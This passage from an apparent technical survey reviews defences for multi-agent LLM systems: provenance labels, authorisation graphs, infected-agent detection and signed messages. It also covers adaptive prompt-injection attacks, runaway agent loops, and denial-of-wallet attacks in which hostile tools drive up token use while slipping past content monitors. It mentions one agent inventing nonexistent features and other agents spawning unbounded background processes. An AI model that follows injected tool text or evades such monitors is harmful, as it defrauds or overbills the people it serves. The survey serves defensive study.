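SafeFlow addresses harmful tasks that an orchestrator has divided into harmless-looking parts. In an example from Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, a user asks for a login token from a configuration file to be sent by email. One agent reads the file, another rewrites the token and a third drafts the message. Each step might be reasonable on its own. SafeFlow therefore attaches labels to the request and delays judgement until it can examine the whole path. Its standard policy has seven labels:

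| Label | Role | What it marks |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `SENSITIVE_READ` | Source | Reading private data |
| `CREDENTIAL_ACCESS` | Source | Access to passwords, keys or tokens |
| `EXTERNAL_SEND` | Sink | Sending data outside |
| `PRIVILEGED_EXEC` | Sink | Running a command with special rights |
| `CODE_EXEC` | Sink | Running code |
| `DESTRUCTIVE_WRITE` | Sink | Deleting or overwriting data |
| `PROMPT_OVERRIDE` | Control | Input to a planner, router or tool policy |

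A language model labels the request, using word patterns and information about the tools, and a planning stage divides the work. The program copies labels along delegations, messages, rewrites and summaries. It runs reversible steps immediately but holds back irreversible ones. For each node, a model then uses the agent's messages and tool records to reconstruct what the agent was doing. Finally, the program applies fixed rules to the complete graph and releases a held action only if the task requires it, its target is authorised and no forbidden path leads to it. In the example, the email stays blocked because a credential label reaches a step that sends data externally.

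A model labels the request, plans the subtasks and reconstructs each node's context, so the results of these three stages can vary between runs. Ordinary code copies the labels and applies the final rules, and these steps are deterministic. But if a model misses a credential at the start, the rules will run correctly on a graph that lacks that credential's label. FIDES is less exposed to this kind of error because its labels come from the data's source.

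Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow, running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, against 440 harmful workflows. They took 110 from each of four benchmarks, which cover prompt injection, unsafe tool use, risky code and harmful web browsing. They also tried changes aimed at SafeFlow's labels and wrapped the requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules.

| Measure | No defence | SafeFlow |
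| :- | -: | -: |
| Attack success rate | 69.3% | 12.7% |
| With four kinds of jailbreak | 74.1–85.5% | 19.1–32.3% |
| With changes designed to evade tracking (average) | 85.9% | 22.7% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 93.6–96.5% | 88.9–92.4% |
| False positives on harmless tasks | 0.8–2.2% | 4.6–7.2% |

The best of three competing defences had an attack success rate of 27.5% without jailbreaks. Changing the model behind SafeFlow had little effect, with average attack success rates between 8.0% and 12.0% for five other models. SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds per harmful workflow. These workflows had only 3 to 10 nodes, so it could add more calls and time on a larger graph.

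Further tests support the idea that labels must pass between nodes. When only three of the seven labels could do so, attack success rose to 22.8%. Expanding the policy from seven labels to 14 reduced attack success to 8.9% but raised false positives from 5.9% to 7.4%. Only the larger version has a label for financial transfers, so a company could not rely on the standard seven for its Payer. The rule for transfers also requires an authorised target account, so SafeFlow would still need something like the supplier register.

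SafeFlow's remaining failures often come from incomplete records. If the log shows one agent reading a secret and another sending a message but does not connect the two, the rules do not detect a forbidden path. An authorised message may also stay blocked because the log lacks proof of the authorisation.

### Comparing a run with a clean plan

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, which uses provenance to compare what an agent did with what its user authorised. It builds two graphs for each run. A planning model that sees only the user's request and the list of tools builds the authorisation graph, which records the expected tool calls and where each important argument may come from. Another model builds the second graph from the log of the actual run, which may include an attacker's text. That text may corrupt the second graph, but disagreements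 with the authorisation graph can reveal the attack.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. A hotel listing contains a false flight code and an instruction to open a web page. The authorisation graph accepts a flight code only from the flight search. The checker doesn't find the false code in the search's original results, so it blocks the booking. It also blocks the page visit, which is unrelated to the task.

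Wang and colleagues compared AuthGraph with nine other defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. These are the results for GPT-4o without a defence, with CaMeL and with AuthGraph:

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
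| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

AuthGraph took 1.9 times as long as an undefended agent, and CaMeL took 9.2 times as long. Removing AuthGraph's check on where arguments come from raised the attack success rate from 1% to 18%. CaMeL might complete more tasks with a model more capable than GPT-4o, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that multi-CaMeL tends to reduce task completion less as models become more capable.

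AuthGraph relaxes the separation its security depends on so that it can complete open-ended tasks. When later steps depend on what the agent finds, the planner reads the outside content and extends the authorisation graph, using only tools from a list fixed beforehand. An attacker can therefore use that content to influence the plan, but only with tools on the list. The checker also uses a language model to assess unexpected tools and any arguments that a text search cannot match.

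The greater weakness for the invoice graph is false data from an authorised source. If the authorisation graph lets `account` come from the invoice, a false account number on the invoice passes. Wang and colleagues exclude this case from their threat model, and they designed AuthGraph for single agents. A developer who adapted it to the invoice graph would have to name the register as the only permitted source of `account`.

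### Looking for infected agents

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) monitors agents' behaviour instead of tracking individual data values. It distinguishes attack agents, which an attacker manipulates directly, from infected agents, which behaved correctly until other agents' messages misled them. If a guard removes only the attack agents, the infected ones keep spreading the harm.

The detector is a graph neural network, a model that learns from nodes and the links between them. It examines the agents' messages and how they change from one round of conversation to the next. Because an infection must come from somewhere, if the detector flags an agent whose neighbours all look normal, it either removes the flag or examines the neighbours again. The system then replaces suspected attack agents with copies of a benign agent and uses a language model to correct the replies of infected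 agents, leaving the links between agents in place.

Zhou and colleagues tested misleading prompts, malicious tools and poisoned memories with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. They define attack success as the share of agents that misbehave. Across five datasets and both models, their defense lowered the average share after three rounds from about 43% to 10%. The paper's stated reduction of 33% is this difference in percentage points. With G-Safeguard, an earlier detector that did not treat infected agents separately, the share was about 16%.

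With GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard reduced successful tool attacks from 67.5% to 2.1%, but misleading prompts about common-sense questions still affected 23.3% of agents, down from 59.3%. It also worked in larger groups without retraining, reducing the rate among 50 agents from 17.3% to 9.2%.

INFA-Guard needs labelled examples for training and at least one round of conversation before it can detect anything. In the invoice graph, a fraud that looks legitimate can reach the Payer on the first pass. Replacing a deceived Reader would not help much, because the replacement would open the same invoice. The method suits long discussions among many agents better than short pipelines that end in a payment.

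### Signatures, filters and permissions

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* measured four more conventional controls, separately and together, in its six-agent system. The study divides its 14 attack routes into four categories: three routes through user input, four through tool outputs, four through messages between agents and three through the orchestrator. For each route, it tested 50 attack texts. These are the success rates by category:

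| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Between agents | Orchestrator |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Warnings in the prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing added | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary filters added | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Role-based tool access added | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection added | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four added | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

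The paper gives an overall rate of 4.2% for the full combination, but its category rates, weighted by the number of routes, average (3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%. The same calculation for the first row reproduces the paper's 31.2%, so the weighting is probably not the cause of the discrepancy. The three models date from 2024, and each rate is the highest among them, so the rates are a poor guide to current models, and the differences between the controls are more informative.

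**Message signing.** Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it. The receiver quarantines unsigned messages. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the content is true. If an invoice deceives the Reader, the Reader's poisoned message still gets a valid signature. The fall from 31% to 2.8% is therefore surprising, since one of the four routes is messages from a compromised agent. The test messages may have lacked valid signatures, or the record of contributors may have exposed them. The same reduction may not occur when a deceived agent signs its own output.

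**Boundary filters.** A filter at each agent checks each message's format and length and uses a small classifier to look for instructions. The filters reduced attacks through tool outputs by more than three quarters but left attacks between agents at 31%, even though they inspected those messages too. The classifier had a false positive rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical run, about 29% of harmless runs would trigger at least one false alarm.

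**Role-based tool access.** A gateway outside the model rejects any tool call that an agent's role does not permit. It stopped every observed attempt to gain extra privileges, because even a completely deceived agent could not use a forbidden tool. But the success rate of attacks between agents stayed at 31%, since an agent can still misuse its permitted tools or pass on false information, as a deceived Analyst does.

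Permissions are harder to manage when agents start subagents. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a trusted program turns the user's authorisation into a grant that specifies the purpose, data labels, operations, sinks and depth of delegation. A subagent's grant must be a subset of its parent's. If the orchestrator gives the Reader permission to open invoices but not to pay them, none of the Reader's subagents can pay them either. *DelegateGuard* does not claim to solve prompt injection, and the orchestrator may still have permission both to open invoices and to pay them.

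Anomaly detection that checks messages against a graph of permitted ones works best against attacks on the orchestrator, which often change the route messages take. It does little against poisoned tool results that follow the normal route, for which the rate fell only from 43% to 38%.

In the study, all four controls together added 225 milliseconds to a run of 4.8 seconds. That delay is short enough to make combining them worthwhile, especially as each covers attacks that others miss.

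### Attackers who adapt to the defence

As with models, fixed tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two prompt-based defences, one that marks which text to trust and one that repeats the user's request after outside content. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. When an automated search adapted the attacks to each defence, more than 95% succeeded.

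The filters in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* build on work that shares their weakness to attacks adapted to the defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a similar filter failed noticeably only when a model revised each attack against that filter for up to ten rounds. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* refined its attack texts against the original warnings in the prompts, but not against the four added controls. This favours the controls in the comparison, and the paper acknowledges that adaptive attackers may do better.

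Training models to resist prompt injection has not eliminated the problem. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues used groups of agents that shared notes while searching for effective injections. Even models that performed well on public tests followed some of the injected instructions, and every target was less resistant to stronger attacking models. The injected goals were harmless tool calls. Google's models ran without their external protections, so the results measure the models' own resistance, not that of a complete product.

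An attacker cannot change a label that ordinary code assigns to an email by rewording the email. Against FIDES or CaMeL, the attacker would have to find a mislabelled source, a tool without a suitable policy or an exception that allows too much. SafeFlow is more exposed because a model determines some of its labels, and its attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 22.7% under attacks aimed at its tracking. If the company takes every account number from the supplier register, a fraudster gains little by rewording the invoice and has more reason to persuade an employee to change the register.

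## Loops with no effective limit

Labels and permissions restrict what an agent may do, but not how often. In the invoice graph, a Checker that finds every version of an invoice doubtful keeps sending it back to the Analyst. Each return triggers two more model calls and adds to `notes`, and the program doesn't count the returns. The only limit is LangGraph's default, which is 25 steps in the JavaScript version and 10,007 in the Python version.

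### What makes an agentic loop infinite

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering costly or state-growing steps with no effective bound. A feedback path is a route through the program that leads back to its start, like the one from the Analyst to the Checker and back. Costly steps include model calls, tool calls and runs of other agents. A state-growing step adds to the data the next pass reads, as the Checker does with `notes`.

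A loop is called infinite if the code sets no effective limit on how many times it can repeat, even if a particular run ends after three passes. Useful iteration looks the same from outside. A coding agent that edits a file, reruns the tests and edits again is working as intended, and needs only a limit in case the tests never pass.

A programmer can usually see from the code when an ordinary loop, such as one that processes ten invoices, will end. The end of an agentic loop often depends on what a model outputs, and the loop may not even appear as one in the code. It can consist of two edges in a graph, or of a tool that calls the agent that called it.

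A bounded run can also reach its limit without making progress. An agent with a limit of 50 turns might search for the same missing file 50 times. Hou and colleagues exclude this case because nobody can tell from the code alone whether a run will make progress.

### An exit is not a bound

An exit is a condition that ends a loop when it becomes true. The invoice graph has one, since the router sends the run to the Payer when `verdict` is "clear". But a model writes `verdict`, so the model controls whether the condition is ever met.

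Hou and colleagues found a less visible case in the open-source project Bisheng. One of its functions calls a language model again whenever the reply includes a tool request. If the request is for a web search, the function appends it and a tool message to the conversation, then sends the longer conversation back to the model. The code's `break` statement exits only an inner loop over the tool requests in one reply, though it can look like an exit from the outer loop. The outer loop continues until a reply includes no tool requests.

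Developers trust exits like this because they usually work. If a model had an independent 50% chance of finishing on each pass, only about one run in 1,000 would last beyond ten passes (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). But on an impossible task, the chance is zero on every pass. Passes also aren't independent, because the model reads much the same context each time and tends to repeat its decision. Exits that depend on a tool's result, an error or a remote system have the same weakness. For example, a loop may wait for a job that has already crashed.

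### Limits that multiply

A limit on an inner loop does not limit the loop around it. Suppose an orchestrator may send a report back for revision up to 10 times. Each revision starts a subagent with a limit of 25 turns, and each turn makes one model call, which the program attempts up to three times if it fails. One request can cause 10 × 25 × 3 = 750 model calls, although each limit looks modest. Without the limit of 10, the inner limits still hold each revision to 75 calls, but nothing limits the number of revisions.

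A single counter for the whole run keeps the loop limits from multiplying. If every agent and retry adds to the same count, and the program stops at 100, the total never exceeds 100, however the developer nests the loops.

A limit can also exist in the code but never take effect. Chen and colleagues found one open-source project with a step-count check that no run could reach. In another, the program reset its count of a subagent's failures each time it wrapped the subagent again, so the count never reached the cap. The maintainers fixed both bugs.

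### How IAL-Scan finds uncovered loops

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan to find these faults by static analysis, which means examining a program without running it. A search for the word `while` would miss the loops that frameworks create and report thousands of harmless ones, so the tool works in four steps:

1. It translates each project into a common representation. A LangGraph edge, a handoff in OpenAI's kit and a delegation in CrewAI all become the same few kinds of record: what controls repetition, what costs money, what grows, where the loop can exit and which limits exist.
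2. It connects these records in a dependence graph. For Bisheng, this graph links the loop to the model call and the growing conversation, with an edge from the end of each pass back to the beginning.
3. It ignores the exits and searches for cycles, using a standard method that finds groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. In the invoice graph, the Analyst and the Checker form such a group. The Reader and the Payer do not belong to it, because no path leads from them and back again.
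4. It identifies what decides whether each cycle continues and checks whether a bound covers the whole repeated path. A turn limit on an inner agent fails this check if the cycle runs outside that agent.

Finally, GPT-5.5 reviews extracts from the code and discards candidates that look harmless. It can remove a candidate but not add one.

When the researchers removed the knowledge of frameworks from the first step, alerts rose from 74 to 276, while real failures among them fell from 68 to 61.

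### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public Python projects that contain agents. It found 340 possible failures in 264 projects, and filtering with GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code for each and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms all had a working limit that the tool could not recognise, such as a counter outside the body of the loop.

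| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Retrying after an error without a cap | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a cap | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Cycle in a workflow graph without an effective bound | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback from a runner, a delegated agent or an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

Developers often add retries to make a program more robust. A planner in the project LiteRAG ignores parsing errors and keeps asking a model for a plan until it gets one that it can parse and accept. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar loop for empty answers. It adds a message asking for real output and calls the model again, so each failure makes the next call longer. An attacker could exploit either loop with input that keeps producing unusable answers.

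The count of 68 is a minimum. IAL-Scan reads only Python code written for eight frameworks, and the reviewers checked only the 74 candidates that GPT-5.5 had kept. Two simpler methods, a coding agent and direct questions to a model, found seven real failures that IAL-Scan had missed. The researchers applied these methods only to the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had found a candidate, so the other 6,285 projects could contain more. IAL-Scan also treats a framework's default limit as sufficient, so it may not flag a cycle whose only bound is LangGraph's default of 10,007 steps.

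The ratio of 47 to 6,549, or 0.7%, is a poor estimate of how common the problem is. The sample contains only public projects with at least one star on GitHub, and companies may write their private agents more or less carefully. The reviewers also confirmed the failures by reading code and did not measure how often any of these loops runs away, and some may never do so.

The precision also depends on the model's filtering. In two repeat runs, the first three steps and the bound check produced the same 340 candidates, but GPT-5.5 kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures, and precision fell to 88% and 86%. The coding agent found 50 of the 68 and raised 140 alerts, though this comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 include only failures that IAL-Scan found.

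### The limits that frameworks offer

The common frameworks all provide some way to stop a loop, but they count different things:

| Framework | Setting | What it does |
| :- | :- | :- |
| LangGraph for Python | `recursion_limit` | Stops after 10,007 super-steps by default |
| LangGraph for JavaScript | `recursionLimit` | Stops after 25 super-steps by default |
| LangChain's older AgentExecutor | `max_iterations` | Limits passes through the loop |
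| OpenAI Agents SDK | `max_turns` | Limits turns and raises an error when a run exceeds them |
| CrewAI | `max_iter` | Limits an agent's iterations |
| AutoGen | `max_turns`, `is_termination_msg` | The first limits turns; the second ends a chat when a message meets a condition |

AutoGen's second setting is an exit, because it depends on what an agent writes. Anthropic's kit sets no limit on turns by default.

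LangGraph's Python default used to be 25 as well, according to a line of its source code quoted in *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)*, a thread on LangChain's forum. LangChain gives the default as 10,000 from version 1.0.6 and 10,007 from version 1.1.4, while its JavaScript documentation still gives 25. In an endless run of the invoice graph, nearly every super-step makes one model call, so the Python default allows about 10,000 calls for a single invoice and the JavaScript default about 25. The higher limit suits long tasks that would otherwise fail halfway, but it is too high to protect a small graph from a wiring mistake.

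Super-steps are also a poor measure of work. nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, describes a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that stayed within a limit of 50 super-steps. According to a reply in the thread, each model call used one super-step, and so did each round of tool calls, however many ran in parallel. The run probably needed only 33 to 35 super-steps. Counted this way, a limit of 50 allows a simple agent 25 model calls, but only 16 if the developer adds one extra node before every model call and another at the start of the run.

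LangGraph's recursion limit counts super-steps, so it doesn't limit repetition inside a node. If a developer puts a retry loop like LiteRAG's inside a node, the node uses one super-step whether it calls the model once or a thousand times, so the loop needs its own cap.

Developers should also check that the limit they set is the one that applies. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf set a limit of 100 that worked on a local machine, but the deployed program still stopped at 25. That error was on the safe side, but the limit applied can also be higher than the one set. LangChain documents a rule that rejects any limit below 25 and falls back to the next setting or the default, so where it applies, a developer who asks for 10 steps gets more.

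One way to check whether a limit works is to run a graph that can't finish. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* has a suitable example, in which two nodes each lead to the other. It advises developers who hit the limit to look for a cycle or, if the graph is complex enough to need more steps, to raise the limit. Its example of a higher limit is 1,000, about a tenth of the current Python default. If the graph has an unintended cycle, raising the limit only lets the cycle repeat more times.

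### When a run hits its limit

When a run exceeds the recursion limit, LangGraph raises an error and does not return the partial result. nirgi wanted to keep that result, and the thread describes several ways to do so. The program can save the state after each super-step, or read the last checkpoint if the graph has a store. Both methods recover the messages so far but not a final structured answer, which the agent produces only on its last turn. A separate limit on model calls can instead end the run normally. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* addresses the same problem. LangGraph for Python also lets a node read how many steps remain and finish early.

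With a checkpoint store, a program can also resume the run under a higher limit, so the error works like a pause. This is useful when a long task was nearly done. But a program that automatically resumes every stopped run adds another outer loop, which needs its own limit.

A limit does not undo what the agent has already done. If an agent stops after emailing 25 of 40 suppliers, a fresh run may email those 25 again. A resumed run can also repeat an action, because LangGraph restarts an interrupted node from its first line. LangChain advises developers to make repeated actions harmless, for example with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a request it has already handled. Such a key could stop the Payer from paying the same invoice twice.

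The invoice graph can avoid most of this with a small bound of its own:

```python
rounds: Annotated[int, operator.add]    # new field in Invoice

def route(state):
    if state["verdict"] == "clear":
        return "payer"
    return "analyst" if state["rounds"] < 3 else "person"
```

The Checker's function adds 1 to `rounds` on every pass, in ordinary code that the model cannot influence. After the third doubtful verdict, the router sends the invoice to a new node, `person`, which alerts an employee and ends the run. If each of the three model nodes makes one call per visit, a run makes at most seven calls, one by the Reader and two in each of three rounds. The checkpoints include `rounds`, so a resumed run continues the count. A new run for the same invoice starts again from zero, so any program that resubmits failed invoices must count its attempts separately.

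### The $47,000 bill

The best-known account of a runaway loop has weaker evidence behind it than its frequent repetition suggests. Chen and colleagues take its $47,000 figure from Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, an article on a developer site. Anhaia traces the story to a Medium post, which the website Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the story to GetOnStack, a company that ran four LangChain agents for market research. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and the exchange continued for 11 days.

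Some details were added to the story later. According to Anhaia, the Medium post mentions only four agents, and Tech Startups added their roles as researcher, analyst, verifier and summariser. The $50 that the run supposedly should have cost comes from Anhaia's example of a spending cap that would have stopped it. Chen and colleagues print a short LangGraph program in which the verifier always returns to the analyst. The program illustrates the fault but does not match the reported system, whose agents sent each other messages. LangGraph's recursion limit would also eventually stop the program.

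The weekly costs that ZenML and Anhaia give also don't add up to the reported bill. Both list $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which total $25,658. Neither explains the remaining $21,342 or reproduces an invoice or a log. Two agents with no turn limit could certainly behave this way, and Hou and colleagues found that fault in 13 projects, but GetOnStack is the only source for the size of the bill. ZenML warns that the company used the story to promote a product for preventing such failures.

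Anhaia recommends a detector that makes a short fingerprint of each tool call and stops the run when a fingerprint repeats. This catches exact repetition with little computation, but changing one word of a request produces a new fingerprint. Anhaia describes the requests in this case only as "effectively the same", so the detector might have missed them. A limit on the number of calls would have worked regardless of the wording.

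### The Devin run

The Devin case has a better source, though a brief one. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) describe 20 tasks that their team at Answer.AI gave the coding agent. Devin failed at 14, succeeded at three and had inconclusive results on three. One of the inconclusive tasks was to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that does not support this. Devin spent more than a day trying different approaches and inventing features that Railway doesn't have.

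This is a first-hand report by named people, but it gives no log, step count or cost. Chen and colleagues add that Devin lacked a halting condition and drained its compute and API budgets, but the original account mentions neither. Devin may have been in an unbounded loop, or it may have had a generous limit and made no progress within it. Outsiders can't tell without seeing its code. It had some way of stopping on at least one other task in the same test, where it "went to sleep" after getting stuck parsing web pages from Google Scholar.

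## Attacks that run up cost, and budgets that cap it

An attacker can also cause a runaway bill on purpose. This attack, called denial of wallet, harms its victim by making a system spend money on computation. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from a 2021 paper by Kelly, Glavin and Barrett on serverless computing, where customers pay for what they use. Agents have the same weakness because the operator pays for every token the model reads or writes, while outsiders supply much of the text. The security foundation OWASP lists the risk as Unbounded Consumption.

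An accidental loop can produce the same bill but is often easier to catch, because a stuck agent tends to repeat one failing action exactly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent with a fingerprint detector, like the one Anhaia recommends, that catches such loops within three repetitions. An attacker can avoid this detector by varying each call. The attack can also stay within every limit in the code, and Hou and colleagues' search for unbounded loops would then miss it. But a huge bill does not prove an attack. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, Discord and files started background processes with no stopping condition after harmless requests.

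A flooding attack sends a server so many requests that other people can't use it. A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the bill, may need only one ordinary request, and can leave the service working. The two harms overlap when a company runs the model on its own hardware. In tests reported in *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), attacked runs roughly halved the speed of other work on the same machines.

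### How an attacker raises the bill

One way to run up an agent's costs is to draw it into a long chain of tool calls. The attacker controls a tool that the agent is already allowed to use, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Each reply from the tool gives the agent a plausible reason to make another call.

An attack that uses oversized outputs can run up cost with fewer calls. A supplier could send an invoice with hundreds of pages of hidden text. The Reader would copy the hidden text into `text`, and the Analyst and the Checker would both have to read it. Like a false account number, this text can do harm without containing any instructions.

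Attackers can also provoke errors. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three agent frameworks, and in all three the program passes a tool's error back to the model, which decides whether to retry. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that failed calls can make token use grow rapidly, because the program resends the system prompt and history with each attempt. *Agents of Chaos* cites earlier work in which prompt injection caused endless action loops with over 80% success.

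Text that stays in the context makes all these routes more expensive, because the program resends it on every later call and the provider charges for it each time.

### The cost of resending history

Suppose a run starts with a context of c tokens, and each turn adds a tokens of model output and tool results. The first turn sends c tokens, the second sends c + a, and turn n sends c + (n − 1)a. The total input over n turns is

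nc + a(0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) = nc + an(n − 1)/2

For c = 2,000 and a = 1,000, a run of 25 turns sends 350,000 tokens, and a run of 250 turns sends about 31.6 million. Ten times the turns therefore cost about 90 times as much. A defender who halves the limit from 250 turns to 125 cuts the maximum to about 8 million tokens, about a quarter of the original.

A large result adds more tokens the earlier it arrives. If a tool returns b tokens on turn j of an n-turn run, the program sends them n − j times, which adds b(n − j) tokens. A result of 30,000 tokens adds 720,000 tokens if it arrives on turn 1 of the 25-turn run, roughly tripling the total, but only 30,000 if it arrives on turn 24.

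Caching lowers the price of resent text, because many providers charge less for input they have recently processed. In the price list that Zhang and colleagues used, Mistral Small 4 costs $0.15 per million new input tokens and a tenth of that for cached ones. With a perfect cache, where each token is billed at full price only once, the input for the 250-turn run would cost $0.51 instead of $4.74. But it would still cost 58 times as much as the 25-turn run. Real caches also miss some of the resent text. In the researchers' tests, caching covered 58% of the input on Mistral and halved the cost, but on Groq, another provider, it covered 2% and saved about 1%.

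The program can also shorten the history it keeps. Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks with the full history, with old tool results deleted, and with short summaries of facts that ordinary code had extracted. On tasks where tools kept repeating earlier facts, keeping the full history cost 21–36% more on average than either alternative. On tasks that needed earlier results, agents with summaries succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other, while agents whose old results had been deleted succeeded in 2 of 12 with each.

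### Three attack studies

In a study published in January 2026, Zhou and colleagues altered the text of tool servers so that the agent had to complete a series of numbered stages and write long filler at each one. The server returned the real result only after the last stage. An automated search refined the text to maximise cost while keeping the final answer correct. They tested six models, including Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Large and Qwen-3-32B, on 464 requests from two tool-use benchmarks.

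The attack raised average output per request from 87–1,298 tokens to 57,000–90,000. The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large on one benchmark. Depending on the model and benchmark, 76–96% of attacked requests produced both the long chain and a correct answer. Without an attack, agents answered 84–100% of requests correctly. The tests used a simulator and tasks that needed only one tool, so the rates may differ in real products.

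Lee, Jang and colleagues (*Overthinking Loops in Agents*, February 2026) showed that an attacker can drive up token use without an automated search. They wrote 14 simple tools that asked the agent to repeat text, go back through stages of refinement or take on unrelated subtasks. They added these to 100 randomly selected normal tools for a general agent, and to 44 normal tools for Qwen-Code, a coding agent. Token use in the general agent rose by a factor of up to 14.6. In Qwen-Code, which they tested with five models, the factor ranged from 5.5 with DeepSeek-V3.2 to 142.4 with MiniMax-M2, whose average rose from 45,900 tokens to 6.5 million.

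The Qwen-Code result comes from only seven programming problems, with a generous limit of 1,000 turns per session. Some runs used up their budgets and produced no answer. The researchers also tried NoWait, which shortens a model's reasoning by suppressing certain words. Token use in the general agent still rose by up to 15.4 times, because the attack adds tool calls and does not depend on long reasoning in any single call.

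The September study by Zhang and colleagues concentrated on tool results that stay in the context. It used six kinds of attack, including ones that started small, varied their format or adjusted their size to stay below a suspected limit. Across 243 runs with six model families, the input to a whole session reached up to 14,293 times the input to its first call. The three headline figures measure different things:

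| Study | Largest factor | What it compares |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Zhou and colleagues | 658 | Output tokens with and without the attack |
| Lee and colleagues | 142.4 | All tokens with and without the attack |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293 | All input in a session and the input to its first call |

The factor of 14,293 is so large partly because the user's opening request was only 2–10 tokens long. By the formula above, a 25-turn run with a = 1,000 has a factor of 175 if it starts with 2,000 tokens and 6,025 if it starts with 50, even though the second run costs slightly less. Even harmless sessions reached a factor of 209.

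At list prices, 69 attacked sessions cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while nine harmless ones cost $0.014 on average and $0.025 at most. The attacked sessions cost nearly 60 times as much on average, but an attacker would need many of them to cause a serious loss. Much of the extra cost came from keeping the agent working. When the researchers compared attacked and harmless sessions with the same four turns and four tool calls, their direct attack cost only 25–31% more.

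Zhang and colleagues also summarise Clawdrain, which studied a hostile skill in a realistic OpenClaw installation with a real model service. Token use rose by six to seven times, which may be closer to what an ordinary user would face than the largest factors in the table.

### Why a correct answer hides the attack

A user who gets the right answer has little reason to check the steps behind it. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the general agent used 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens on a set of science questions, while its accuracy stayed between 90% and 102% of the normal level for most models. On a standard set of programming tasks, however, three models fell below 10% accuracy, which a user would notice.

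Monitors that look for harmful content also miss the attack, because each step looks like part of the task. Zhou and colleagues prompted the models to watch for suspicious behaviour in their own work and used two safety models to judge the complete record of each run. Each of these checks flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. A filter for statistically unusual text did no better, because the attacker's text looked more ordinary than some genuine tool descriptions.

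Measuring prompt growth works better than reading content. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that stops a run when the prompt grows by more than 10,000 tokens in one turn, or by more than three times its initial size if the increase also exceeds 2,000 tokens. It raised false alarms in 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. An attacker who knows the thresholds can stay just below them, so the researchers combined the monitor with limits on total tokens, tool calls and money. They tested the combination on seven attacks, most of them designed to evade the growth monitor, and none cost more than $0.105 before a limit stopped it. These tests were calculations on prepared sequences, so they do not show what an attacker could achieve by adapting to a live system.

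### Overruns in practice

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their budgets, taken from public bug reports between 2023 and 2026. The cases come from 21 projects, including LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Claude Code. They are software faults, not attacks, but an attacker could provoke some of the same faults.

Khan sorted these cases, together with 47 related reports of missing features and known gaps, into eight causes:

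| Cause | Reports |
| :- | -: |
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that the operator can't see or that the program miscounts | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Work handed to several agents at once | 11 |
| Settings that the program silently drops | 6 |
| Images and other media that use unexpectedly many tokens | 6 |

A second reviewer agreed only moderately with this sorting, so the counts are approximate. The largest loss was about $2,150, less than a twentieth of the $47,000 in the better-known story. One Claude Code user lost $235 in four days. In another case, a component meant to observe an agent sent up to two million tokens in a single model call. Maintainers often fixed such bugs within days, but Khan found no case where a bug was fixed before a user had paid. The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for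 projects and reports that mentioned them.

### Reserving money before a call

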